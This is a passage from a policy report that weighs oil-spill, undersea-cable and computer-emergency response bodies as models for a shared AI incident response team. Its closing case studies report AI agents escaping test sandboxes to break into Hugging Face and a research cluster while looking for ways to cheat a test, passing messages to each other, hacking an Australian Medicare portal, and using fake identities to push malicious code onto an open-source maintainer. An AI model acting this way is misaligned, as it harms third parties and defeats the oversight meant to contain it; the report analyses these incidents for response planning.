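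The owner of a broken cable also pays for the repair. In the Atlantic, the owner paid for fuel, overtime, port charges, hired equipment and the voyage in both directions. All owners paid the same standing charge per unit, but repairs cost more for an owner whose cable was remote. Each owner had to supply its own spare cable. If another member agreed, the owner could use that member's compatible spares, but then had to replace them or pay for them.

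A ship that had done no relevant work for three months could hold exercises for up to 20 days a year, and all the members in its half of the ocean shared the cost. Unlike OSRL's members, they could not save money by skipping practice.

The Southeast Asian cooperative also saved money on crews. It kept one ship in Singapore and another in Manila, with a spare-cable depot at Sembawang in Singapore. Both ships initially had reduced crews, and the operators arranged to bring either one up to full strength when needed. The first ship called would normally sail within 24 hours, and the second within two to three days. Members who wanted both ships ready within 24 hours could request full crews with six months' notice and pay the extra cost. This is a sensible compromise when two emergencies in the same week are possible but unusual.

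### When several cables fail together

If two Atlantic members wanted the same ship, they and the ship operators first had to try to agree on who would get it. If they couldn't agree and no other suitable ship was free, the cable with more accounting units had priority. Its owner could divert a ship already on its way to a cable with fewer units, until the crew had hooked that cable and begun to recover it.

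The larger owner had to pay for the diversion, the ship's later journey to the smaller cable and the smaller owner's direct extra costs. It did not have to pay for rerouting the smaller owner's traffic, which could well have been the bigger loss.

In Southeast Asia, the ship repaired faults in the order owners reported them, unless the owners agreed otherwise. A crew that had started a repair finished it. This arrangement resembles OSRL's first-come, first-served rule. It protects small owners, but it may leave a major cable out of service while the crew repairs a minor one.

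The Atlantic rule sends the ship to the cable with the most capacity, even if that cable serves a large country with a dozen others and an island has lost its only one. Priority by size of contribution would be even harder to defend in an AI emergency, because a small developer's model could be doing more harm than a large developer's. Constable and colleagues report that some cable owners prefer to work out the order among themselves, without a formal rule. That might work for companies that deal with each other every month, but it would be a poor plan for rival developers facing their first crisis together.

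If every ship was unavailable, an Atlantic cable owner could charter one from outside with the committee's approval. The members in that half of the ocean also shared the reasonable extra cost compared with an ordinary repair, which gave them all some reason not to let the fleet become too small.

### Why free-riding is limited

A cable repair mainly benefits one identifiable owner, and the ships can refuse to serve an owner that doesn't pay. If a member of the Atlantic cooperative left an undisputed bill unpaid for 180 days, the other members in its zone had to cover the debt. The committee's chairman would then normally tell the ships to stop working on the defaulter's cables. Even after paying, the defaulter had to put down a deposit before each repair.

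The *Atlantic Cable Maintenance and Repair Agreement* also dealt with less obvious ways of avoiding a fair share:

- An owner could not wait for a cable to break and then join, because the cooperative did not accept cables with faults that affected traffic.
- It could not enrol only the riskiest stretch. It had to bring in all of the cable that lay in the region and that it was responsible for maintaining.
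- It could not withdraw a healthy cable during the three-year term unless it was closing that cable for good.

Southeast Asian members had more freedom to leave, but only after three years and with two years' notice.

An AI response organisation could copy the rules on joining and leaving fairly easily, but refusing service to developers that had not paid their fees would be much harder. A broken cable mostly hurts its owner and the owner's customers, who can complain or move elsewhere. If a developer's AI agent was attacking hospitals, refusing to help would mostly hurt the hospitals.

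### Private contracts

Around 2015, SubCom and Alcatel Submarine Networks, two companies that lay cables, began to offer an alternative to the cooperatives in which each cable owner negotiates its own contract with the ship operator. The operator still spreads the cost of a ship over many customers, but it bears the risk of having too few. In a cooperative, the owners bear that risk, and when one retires a cable, the others pay more. Both kinds of agreement usually last five years.

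There is little evidence that either model repairs cables better. Constable and colleagues found no significant difference in the performance measures they use, and the repair method is the same. Some large owners buy both to avoid depending on one supplier. In a survey for the study, 65 per cent of network owners thought competition between the two models was good for the industry, while 30 per cent of ship operators (roughly three of the ten or so that took part) said it had led to bad results in some regions.

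Competition can also leave ships idle. The Atlantic cooperative and its private competitor have six ships between them, each busy only 25 to 40 per cent of the time. Constable and colleagues calculate that five would be enough. The sixth seems unnecessary in an average year, but it might help members after an earthquake.

### The Tonga repair

A repair begins when the staff who monitor a cable notice a fault and call the maintenance provider. The ship is typically ready to sail within 24 hours, and the average journey takes seven or eight days. The crew finds the cable, lifts it to the surface and splices in a new section. Bad weather or a missing permit can delay any of these steps.

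On 15 January 2022, an undersea volcano erupted near Tonga and broke the country's only international cable. The cable ran 827 kilometres to Fiji and had cost $15 million to lay in 2013, according to Reuters' *How engineers will repair the undersea communications cable*. Tonga's main telecoms operators took five days to set up even a limited satellite connection.

SubCom's ship Reliance left Port Moresby in Papua New Guinea, about 4,700 kilometres from Tonga, on 20 January. The voyage took ten days, according to the Commonwealth Telecommunications Organisation. Total Telecom's *Tonga back online as submarine cable repaired* reports that the cable was first expected to be working again by 10 February, but bad weather and unexpectedly severe damage delayed the repair.

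The crew found about 80 kilometres of cable in pieces. SBS's *Tonga back online after 38 days of no internet* reports that the eruption had moved one section five kilometres and buried another under 30 centimetres of silt. The crew did some of the work in water 2.5 kilometres deep. The ship replaced a 92-kilometre section, which took 20 days according to DW's *Tonga reconnects to internet after volcano eruption* (2022). CTO says the repair took two weeks, perhaps because it left out some of the delays.

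| Stage | Dates in 2022 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the eruption to the ship's departure | 15–20 January | 5 |
| Voyage to the cable | 20–30 January | 10 |
| Search, repair and delays at sea | 30 January–22 February | 23 |
| Total | 15 January–22 February | 38 |

When Tonga's international link came back, the domestic cable to the Vava'u islands was still out of service, according to The Record's *Tonga submarine cable repaired, restoring internet after eruption*.

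The Tonga repair was much harder than mending a cable cut by an anchor. Even so, more than a third of the outage had passed before the ship arrived. A ship based closer to Tonga could have saved several days. But a second cable on a different route might have kept the country online throughout, so paying for a response team does not remove the need for a backup.

### Old ships and short contracts

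By 2040, 15 maintenance ships will need replacing, and Asia may need another five to keep up with new cables. Constable and colleagues, who work for the research company TeleGeography and the consultancy Infra-Analytics, estimate the total cost at $3 billion. The SubOptic Association, an industry body, sponsored their study.

The estimate assumes that every new ship can lay cables as well as repair them. At the study's prices, 20 repair-only ships would cost $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion. The need for extra ships is uncertain, because it depends on how fast demand for data grows and how often cables break. The need for replacements is more certain, because it depends mostly on the age of the existing ships and an assumed working life of 40 years.

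Operators hesitate to order a ship that will last 40 years when their customers sign five-year contracts. They also face pressure to cut prices at each renewal. Half of the cable owners in the survey wanted lower prices, although half also said they would pay more for shorter queues or faster repairs. Constable and colleagues recommend contracts of at least ten years, which would make it easier to borrow money for a ship.

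For two decades, operators mostly avoided the problem by converting second-hand ships from the oil and gas industry. One operator bought and converted a ship for $38 million in 2019, but a suitable conversion in 2025 would have cost $95 million to $130 million, about as much as a new repair ship from an Asian yard.

Members can easily mistake a low standing charge for efficiency when the charge is low because the equipment is old and near the end of its life. An AI response team would have this problem sooner, because its tools might need replacing every year or two rather than every 40 years.

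### Queues and permits

Repair ships in Southeast Asia are often busy for more than 80 or 90 per cent of the year. Constable and colleagues treat 60 per cent as the most a fleet can be in use without a serious risk of queues. A damaged cable in the region may therefore have to wait for a ship, and the ship may then have to wait for permission to work.

Governments require permits for repairs in their territorial waters, and often in the wider zones where they control economic activity. India also asks for a corporate bond, and Indonesia restricts the use of foreign ships. In the South China Sea, where several states claim the same waters, an owner may not know whose permission is enough. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations issued non-binding guidelines in 2019 that encouraged faster permits. A larger fleet would not shorten these delays. An AI response team might similarly arrive within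 hours and then wait days for legal access to a data centre.

Pooling also works less well when a single cause, such as an earthquake or sabotage, breaks several cables at once. The European Commission's 2025 action plan on cable security says existing ships have repaired cables reasonably quickly, but there are too few to deal with simultaneous attacks in different European seas. Cable owners have little commercial reason to pay for enough ships to cover a coordinated attack that may never happen.

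### Technology companies as the main new owners

Content providers, the large technology companies that run online services, now invest more in new cables than all other owners combined. They account for every new private or shared transatlantic cable due to enter service between 2024 and 2027. As telecoms companies retire their older cables, votes in the cooperatives will shift towards these newer owners.

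By 2027 content providers will wholly or partly own about 482,000 kilometres of cable. At the generic fee of $100 per kilometre, this would bring in about $48 million a year, enough to cover the fixed costs of three older ships. If content providers hired their own ships and left the shared agreements, the remaining owners would have to pay more or accept a smaller fleet. Constable and colleagues stress that no content provider suggested doing this. However, the network company Global Crossing set a precedent in 1999 when it bought a ship operator, partly to secure maintenance for its own cables.

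A shared organisation for AI would have the same weakness from the start, because there are only a few frontier developers. If one of the largest left because it decided its own team was good enough, the others might struggle to fund the organisation without it.

### Public money for repair ships

Some governments have decided that commercial agreements don't give them enough protection. In the United States, a law passed in December 2019 created a Cable Security Fleet of up to two privately owned, American-flagged ships. It authorised the government to pay $5 million a year for each ship in return for being able to call on it in an emergency. The payment is effectively a standing charge funded by taxpayers, and would cover about a third of an older ship's fixed costs, so the operator would still need commercial work.

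The European Union has considered a reserve of emergency repair ships, possibly with joint public and private funding. As of June 2025, it had not disclosed how it would pay for one. Japan was planning subsidies, and India had said it would invest in cable maintenance in the Indian Ocean. A 2024 report from a policy institute argued that Australia depended entirely on foreign-controlled private ships. The nearest take about a week to reach its coast.

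Public money would pay for protection that individual cable owners have little reason to buy. But it would not immediately produce people who know how to join cables at sea, and each ship needs two full crews. Only about a fifth of respondents to the industry survey favoured government support for new ships. Many of the rest probably worried about the conditions, since a government that helps to buy a ship may insist on using it first in a major outage. The 1998 Atlantic contract already allowed for governments to requisition ships without the committee's consent. If several cables failed during a conflict, members could lose the use of a ship they had paid to keep ready.

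## How computer emergency response teams are funded and work together

Unlike a cable repair crew, a CERT usually can't fix the affected system itself, because someone else owns it. The team studies the problem, warns people who may be affected and helps them find a fix, but each owner decides whether to install it. CERTs handle problems that resemble AI incidents much more closely than oil spills or broken cables do. However, governments pay for a large part of the CERT network, so it only partly supports the case for an industry-funded model.

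### From the Morris worm to a network of teams

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they became too slow to use, though it destroyed no files. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, but nobody made a proper count. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and wrote fixes within days. Distributing the fixes was harder, because many sites had disconnected from the network to escape the worm and could no longer receive emailed instructions for stopping it.

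Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University as a permanent point of contact. Other agencies and countries soon set up their own teams. When another worm spread in October 1989, these teams struggled to coordinate, and in 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

FIRST has more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). They range from national CERTs to the in-house teams of companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung. FIRST describes its members as teams that work together voluntarily. It gives them confidential channels and regular meetings, but does not send out responders. The main benefit is probably that a team in one country already knows whom to call in another.

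### What a CERT does

Much of a coordinating CERT's work concerns software flaws that attackers have not yet used. A researcher reports a flaw, and the CERT confirms it, works out which products contain it and privately contacts the companies that make them. They agree on a date for everyone to publish the fix and the warning together. They keep the flaw secret until then because describing it before a fix is available would mainly help attackers.

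A CERT cannot order a company to write a fix, but it can give the company a reason to hurry by setting a deadline after which it will publish the flaw. Under its policy, CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix is ready.

During an attack, a CERT may analyse the malicious code, tell others how to recognise it and advise the victim. A company's own team can also disconnect a machine, because the company owns it. AI incidents would involve a similar division of labour, since often only the developer can switch a model off.

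A recent test of coordinated disclosure involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. Security researchers whose audits used OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP and reported them privately. The project released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But news of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

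By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. This is a fairly good outcome, though it's hard to know how much was due to coordination or luck. Large organisations could restrict their sites while they installed the fix, but a small business with no technical staff may not have known there was a problem. The leak also suggests that keeping a flaw secret for 45 days will be less useful if AI lets attackers turn a rumour into a working attack within hours.

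### Who pays for the network

Governments pay for most national CERTs. The American one is now part of CISA, and CERT/CC has relied on federal money since DARPA set it up. A government can justify the cost because the benefits reach far beyond any one company, and can help victims who could not afford a subscription.

Company teams are simpler because the employer pays, decides whom to hire and gets most of the benefit. A large technology company may have a very capable team, but other companies have no right to call on it.

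Sector sharing centres are the closest match to an industry-funded body. American banks set up the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged industries to share warnings about threats. Members pay dues based on their size and receive alerts, analysis and exercises in return. FS-ISAC has lasted because banks face many of the same attackers, and because it can withhold alerts from banks that don't pay. But the dues mostly pay for information, so a bank whose systems fail still needs its own staff or a contractor to restore them. The White House's AI Action Plan calls for a sharing centre for AI too.

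FIRST also charges its member teams dues, which support the association and its work. Its 820 teams show that organisations with very different funders, including competitors, can keep working together for decades at a low cost. They are not evidence that companies will jointly pay for people on standby, because each team's own funder pays its responders.

### The Conficker Working Group

In November 2008 a worm called Conficker began to spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but a security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it in January. The worm could let its unknown author control millions of machines.

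The main account of the response to the Conficker worm is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. It draws on interviews with 15 of the people involved, who also reviewed the draft, so its assessment of their success largely reflects their own views.

Each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses every day and tried to contact them for new instructions. The malware's author could predict the list and only had to register one address on it. Researchers worked out the formula that generated the list, so defenders could calculate the addresses in advance and register them all first.

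A security company, FireEye, had recently tried this against Srizbi, another network of infected computers. It kept the criminals out for about two weeks but could not afford to continue, and they regained control.

The Rendon Group lists 30 members of the joint effort against Conficker, including Microsoft, Cisco, Facebook, competing antivirus companies and the operators of .com and .org. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, waived its registration fees, and most of the companies that registered the addresses charged nothing. This removed the cost that had stopped FireEye. Georgia Tech stored most of the data about infected machines because competing companies accepted a university as neutral. Rival AI developers would probably want a similar arrangement for their logs.

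The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April 2009, spread across 116 domains such as .com and the national ones. The group had less than three weeks to reach the operators of more than 100 national domains. Most cooperated, although a few said their countries' rules prevented it. On 1 April the group blocked every address.

This was impressive work for volunteers, many of whom worked nights and weekends on top of full-time jobs. But the plan required near perfection, and in March they had already failed to register two or three addresses (The Rendon Group gives both numbers), which let some infected machines upgrade to the new version. Nearly a million machines upgraded in all.

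Nobody had the authority to assign tasks. One member said people would have quit if anyone had tried to force them. Several thought two or three paid staff could have checked the lists and prevented some errors, and nobody asked for more than five. Others doubted that staff would have made much difference.

The group barely attempted the clean-up. At least five million computers remained infected, and one member called this part of the work an "absolute failure". Security companies can charge an internet provider for cleaning up its customers' machines, but nobody had a reason to pay for cleaning up the whole internet. The US government had funded some of the early analysis of the worm, but otherwise contributed little. Its CERT joined the mailing list only in mid-March. Most of the members who commented said that the group gave the government information but rarely received any in return.

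None of the people interviewed recommended a standing organisation to manage all threats. They argued that every threat is different, and preferred small groups that form as needed and share some permanent tools. This is probably the best evidence from the history of CERTs against a standing team for AI. Their model worked partly because the main participants already knew each other and had weeks to organise against Conficker. It also left them exhausted. When asked if they could have handled two such worms at once, one member said there was "no chance", and another thought that Zeus, a different piece of malware, had grown because everyone was busy with Conficker.

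A reasonable compromise for AI would be a small permanent staff that maintains contacts, tools and records, and brings in specialists for each incident. This would cost far less than a fleet of ships, but it would only work if developers agreed beforehand to release their specialists, since volunteers can refuse.

### The CVE contract scare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known security flaw its own number, so that CERTs and security companies know they are talking about the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with CISA, and organisations around the world use the numbers for free.

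On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that funding for the CVE programme would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. According to The Record, the contract supported a website and about a dozen analysts, and the extension lasted 11 months. Many technology companies could easily have afforded a dozen analysts, but they had no need to pay while the government did, so no other funder was ready to take over when the contract nearly lapsed.

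Some of the programme's board members then set up a CVE Foundation. They want CISA to be one of several contributors, but CISA published plans that appeared to assert control over the programme. The European Union opened a separate vulnerability database. More funders would make another sudden lapse less likely, but separate catalogues could bring back the confusion that CVE was meant to prevent.

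CISA and MITRE have renegotiated their contract, so the CVE programme is no longer at immediate risk of losing its funding. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, 2026) cites sources who say the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. But even board members cannot see the contract, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

The CVE programme's long-term governance is less settled. In June, there was a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The number of flaws is surging too. In September, CISA published a plan to improve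 the quality of the records, but experts were sceptical, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures that would show whether quality was improving (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

### MS-ISAC starts charging fees

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves American state and local governments. It shares warnings, helps with incidents and monitors members' networks. Federal support began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), and membership was free. In 2025 CISA ended a $10 million partnership with the centre's parent, the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The parent made up the shortfall from March, but the remaining federal funding stopped on 30 September, and the centre began to charge fees.

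Members had said that they valued the service. In figures that the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources* cites, 95 per cent said their cybersecurity would suffer without it, and 83 per cent said they would find it difficult to replace. Most of them then left. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) gives the numbers:

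| Members | 30 September 2025 | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| All organisations | 18,574 | 5,618 |

The centre had lost about 70 per cent of its members in less than nine months. The chief executive of its parent organisation still called keeping almost half of the states a "huge success", given the short notice and the pressure on public budgets. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left because it decided membership was not worth the money.

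Some states have paid for membership on behalf of all their eligible public bodies. Eleven had committed to do so by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026). The number reached fifteen by June. These statewide memberships brought in 2,895 local organisations, slightly more than the roughly 2,700 that had joined separately. GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that Texas bought cover through November 2026 for more than 6,000 public bodies. That is more than the centre's entire membership in June, so many eligible bodies had evidently not signed up even though their state had paid.

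The centre has cut staff and automated some of its work. Its parent still subsidises it and gives free or discounted membership to 254 of the smallest local governments. The chief executive expects more stability by the end of 2026 and insists that the quality of the centre's threat information has not fallen. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would make the government resume its funding.

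Frontier developers have much more money than a rural county, so fees would be less of an obstacle for them. But they could still praise a shared response team in a survey and then decline to pay for it. The team's founders would learn more from signed commitments to pay than from expressions of support. Starting with free membership and introducing fees later would also be risky, because companies would not have budgeted for them.

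### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union instead pays private companies in advance to be available for major cyber incidents. In August 2025 the European Commission put ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in charge of this Cybersecurity Reserve, with a contribution of €36 million (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). By June 2026 the Reserve had 47 providers, according to Poireault's *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (2026).

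Victims can't call the Reserve themselves. Under the European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, a request from a member state works as follows:

1. The national CERT or crisis authority submits the request on the victim's behalf. It describes the incident, the help it needs and what it has already done.
2. ENISA has to reply within 48 hours.
3. If ENISA approves, a provider starts work under an agreement that covers liability. The victim may be a party to it.
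4. Within two months of the end of the work, the authority reports on the results and the lessons.

A 48-hour limit on replying may be acceptable for rebuilding a hospital's network, but it would be far too slow for stopping an AI agent that was still attacking, especially as the responders would still have to start work after replying. Oil Spill Response Limited normally rings a member back within ten minutes.

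The rules ENISA applies to competing requests are better suited to AI than those of the oil and cable organisations. ENISA considers how severe the incident is, how essential the victim's services are, whether the damage could spread to other countries and what the requester has done to help itself. It does not consider who asked first or who paid most. If two requests rank equally, a member state's request comes before one from an EU institution or a non-EU country.

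The Act also lets providers convert unused response hours, which the EU has bought in advance, into exercises, training or other preparation. Providers have to state the terms of this conversion when they bid for the work. An AI response organisation could easily copy this, and it would make the standing charge easier to defend after a year without incidents.

The Reserve's budget of €36 million is small. Spread evenly over the 2025–2027 funding programme, it comes to €12 million a year, or about €255,000 a year for each provider, which might pay for two or three specialists. Oil Spill Response Limited collected more than €36 million in membership fees in 2025 alone. The Reserve can be cheaper because its providers have other customers, but like a commercial retainer, it could run short of people in a Europe-wide attack. How well it would cope depends on how much time the providers have firmly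 set aside.

It's hard to judge how well the Reserve works in practice because ENISA would not reveal who had used it or for what. Secrecy protects victims, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the Reserve has handled a serious incident. The Reserve covers all member states, and Moldova was the only outside country to have benefited by May 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. Ukraine gained access in June. The Council can approve support for an outside country for up to a year, and can renew its approval.

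ENISA is also developing a certification scheme for security providers and consulted the public on it until 13 September 2026. Companies in the Reserve will have two years to obtain certification once the scheme applies. They have already had to pass an ownership check, which ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* describes as a test of whether member states, their nationals or those of certain other eligible countries control the company. Europe has enough security companies for this to be practical. A similar rule for AI incidents could exclude many of the people who understand the models best, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

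## Deciding which AI incidents a shared team could handle

The term "AI incident" covers events as different as the theft of a model and a break-in by an AI agent that nobody instructed to attack. In many incidents, only the developer can take the most urgent step. Before a company agrees to pay a standing charge, it needs to know which work the shared team would do and which would stay with its own staff.

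The procedure below is an original proposal, not an established method:

1. List the types of incident, grouped by what responders would have to do.
2. For each type, list the actions needed to contain it, investigate it and help people recover.
3. For each action, ask who has the access, the skill and the legal right to take it.
4. Pool an action only if several firms would need it and an outsider could do it.

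Existing lists mostly don't group incidents by the kind of help needed. China's 2025 guidelines on generative AI emergencies, for example, sort them into ten categories and four levels of severity (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A severity level helps an official decide how urgently to act, but not whom to send. A hospital needs much the same help whether a criminal used an agent to break into its systems or the agent broke in by itself, even though these are very different problems for a regulator.

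At the third step, the answer is sometimes neither the developer nor a shared team. For example, only a cloud company can switch off a machine it rents out, and victims decide who may examine their servers. The fourth step excludes a good deal of other work. An outsider can't retrain a developer's model, and companies would gain little from sharing the cost of an expert in one firm's internal software.

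### Incidents and actions

The table applies the procedure to seven types of incident. The entries are judgements, and the last column is the most debatable.

| Incident | Actions only the developer can take | Actions a shared team could take | Case for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a third party's systems | Stop the agent, cancel its credentials, hand over its logs | Forensics, help for the victim, warnings to other services the agent used | Strong |
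| Someone steals model weights | Close the breach, replace keys, explain what the model can do | Trace copies with cloud firms and hosting sites, warn other developers about the method | Moderate, and weak if a state is the thief |
| A developer discovers a dangerous capability after release | Restrict access, add safeguards, roll back to an older version | Reproduce the behaviour, check whether other firms' models have it | Moderate |
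| Criminals misuse a model on a large scale | Suspend accounts, tighten filters, search its own logs | Connect activity across companies, help victims | Strong |
| Several firms' models have the same flaw | Fix its own model | Test all the models, supply reserve computing power, coordinate disclosure | Strong |
| An open-weight model causes harm | Stop distributing it, publish a safer version | Ask hosting sites and cloud firms to remove copies, help victims, publish ways to detect its use | Strong for the public, weak for most members |
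| A model copies itself onto rented computers | Identify the model, cancel its credentials, protect the original | Look for copies, ask cloud firms to shut down machines, preserve evidence | Strong, but nobody has tested it |

Stolen weights are a hard case. According to *AI Security Priorities*, AI companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone. That supports pooling resources, but a shared team might not be able to handle these threats either. An intelligence service that steals a model doesn't need to post it on a public site, and can run it on computers that no cloud company controls. The team would probably achieve more by warning other developers how the thief got in than by trying to trace the model. Tracing is more promising when a criminal tries to sell or publish the weights.

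More than 20 experts ranked priorities for the same agenda. Playbooks for incident response came third for cost-effectiveness but were not in the top ten for importance. This seems about right for theft, where a plan is cheap and worth having but much less valuable than preventing the theft.

If users find that a released model gives real help with making a biological weapon, the developer has to restrict it. An outside team can still reproduce the behaviour and test for it in competing models, which the developer may not be allowed or willing to test. The team would have to keep the details within a very small group, because a full description would help an attacker.

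Large-scale misuse suits a shared team better. A criminal banned by one company can open an account with another, and neither company can see the other's logs. Flaws common to several models also suit a shared team, and are similar to the software flaws for which CERTs already coordinate the response. Each developer fixes its own product, but somebody has to test them all and agree a date for publishing the flaw. Testing many models quickly takes a lot of computing power, so the team would need a reserve of it or a firm promise of it from a cloud company.

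Open-weight models are a difficult case for a response team funded by companies. Nobody can recall the copies, so the team could mostly just help victims and send requests to hosting sites. But a company that sells access to a closed model gains little when the team responds to incidents involving someone else's free model. The members might reasonably leave this work out of the charter, and a government would then have to pay for it.

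### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

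Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes closing the holes, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish responders from attackers. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

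Hugging Face advises other organisations to vet a model of this kind before they need it. A shared team could keep one ready, with computers to run it on, and lend both to victims. This would have saved Hugging Face some time, but it would help a hospital far more, because a hospital is unlikely to have spare AI hardware or anyone who knows how to use it.

The team might also have found the source sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

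- 11 July: the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- 13–19 July: agents attacked OpenAI's own internal networks, and eventually gained full control of a research cluster.
- 19 July: OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face.

If Hugging Face had been able to call a shared team, the team could have sent every developer a description of the attack and asked them to search their logs. If OpenAI had found the match on 15 July, it could have stopped its agents four days before its own alert, and perhaps before they took over the cluster. This is probably the largest gain a shared team could have made, but it depends on developers searching promptly when the team asks. Hugging Face's public notice had already been online for three days when OpenAI's alert came, and OpenAI made the connection only after the alert.

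A shared team could not have prevented the break-in. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own system in hindsight, but it suggests that the easiest improvement was inside the company. OpenAI itself also had to stop the test runs, quarantine the main model's weights and delay other training.

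Some of the later work would have been easier to share. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly. It brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what happened on both companies' networks. Other developers may need the same help, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

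### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 while researching medical spending. It had failed to get non-public data from another agency, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

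Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June–12 August, at the latest | 54 |
| From the internal record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August–10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10–19 September | 9 |
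| Total | 19 June–19 September | 92 |

A shared team could not have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of agent runs that no outsider had access to.

The next 29 days are harder to judge. A team with good government contacts could have delivered the news within hours, but only if OpenAI had asked for its help. A company that is slow to tell a victim may be as slow to tell a response team, so a legal deadline for reporting would probably have helped more.

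The team would most clearly have helped in the last nine days. OpenAI emailed an address that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours, and staff then took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. A responder with the right telephone number and OpenAI's logs might have reached the agency and confirmed the flaw in a day or two.

The same responders could also have checked other agencies' systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. One team that knew what traces the agent left could examine all four systems more easily than four agencies starting separately.

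### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On 28 July, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI had been running a hacking exercise with internet access enabled and the developers' misuse filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

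In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, but a human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting harm.

A shared team would not have contained this incident any faster, because AISI controlled the machines and acted quickly. It might have helped with the aftermath. AISI worked with GitHub, where the agent had posted the code, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted, and also had to investigate models from two companies. A team with standing contacts at GitHub and both developers might have saved a few days of organising, which is useful but would not justify a large standing charge.

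The AISI case also raises the question of who may call the team out. AISI tests models but doesn't develop them, so it would not be an ordinary paying member. On 29 July, Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, told OpenAI about another incident. According to OpenAI, a test environment had internet access by mistake, and the name of the exercise's fictional target matched a real domain. Testers may be the first to notice an incident, so a sensible charter would let them call the team out and charge the developer for any work beyond the first few days.

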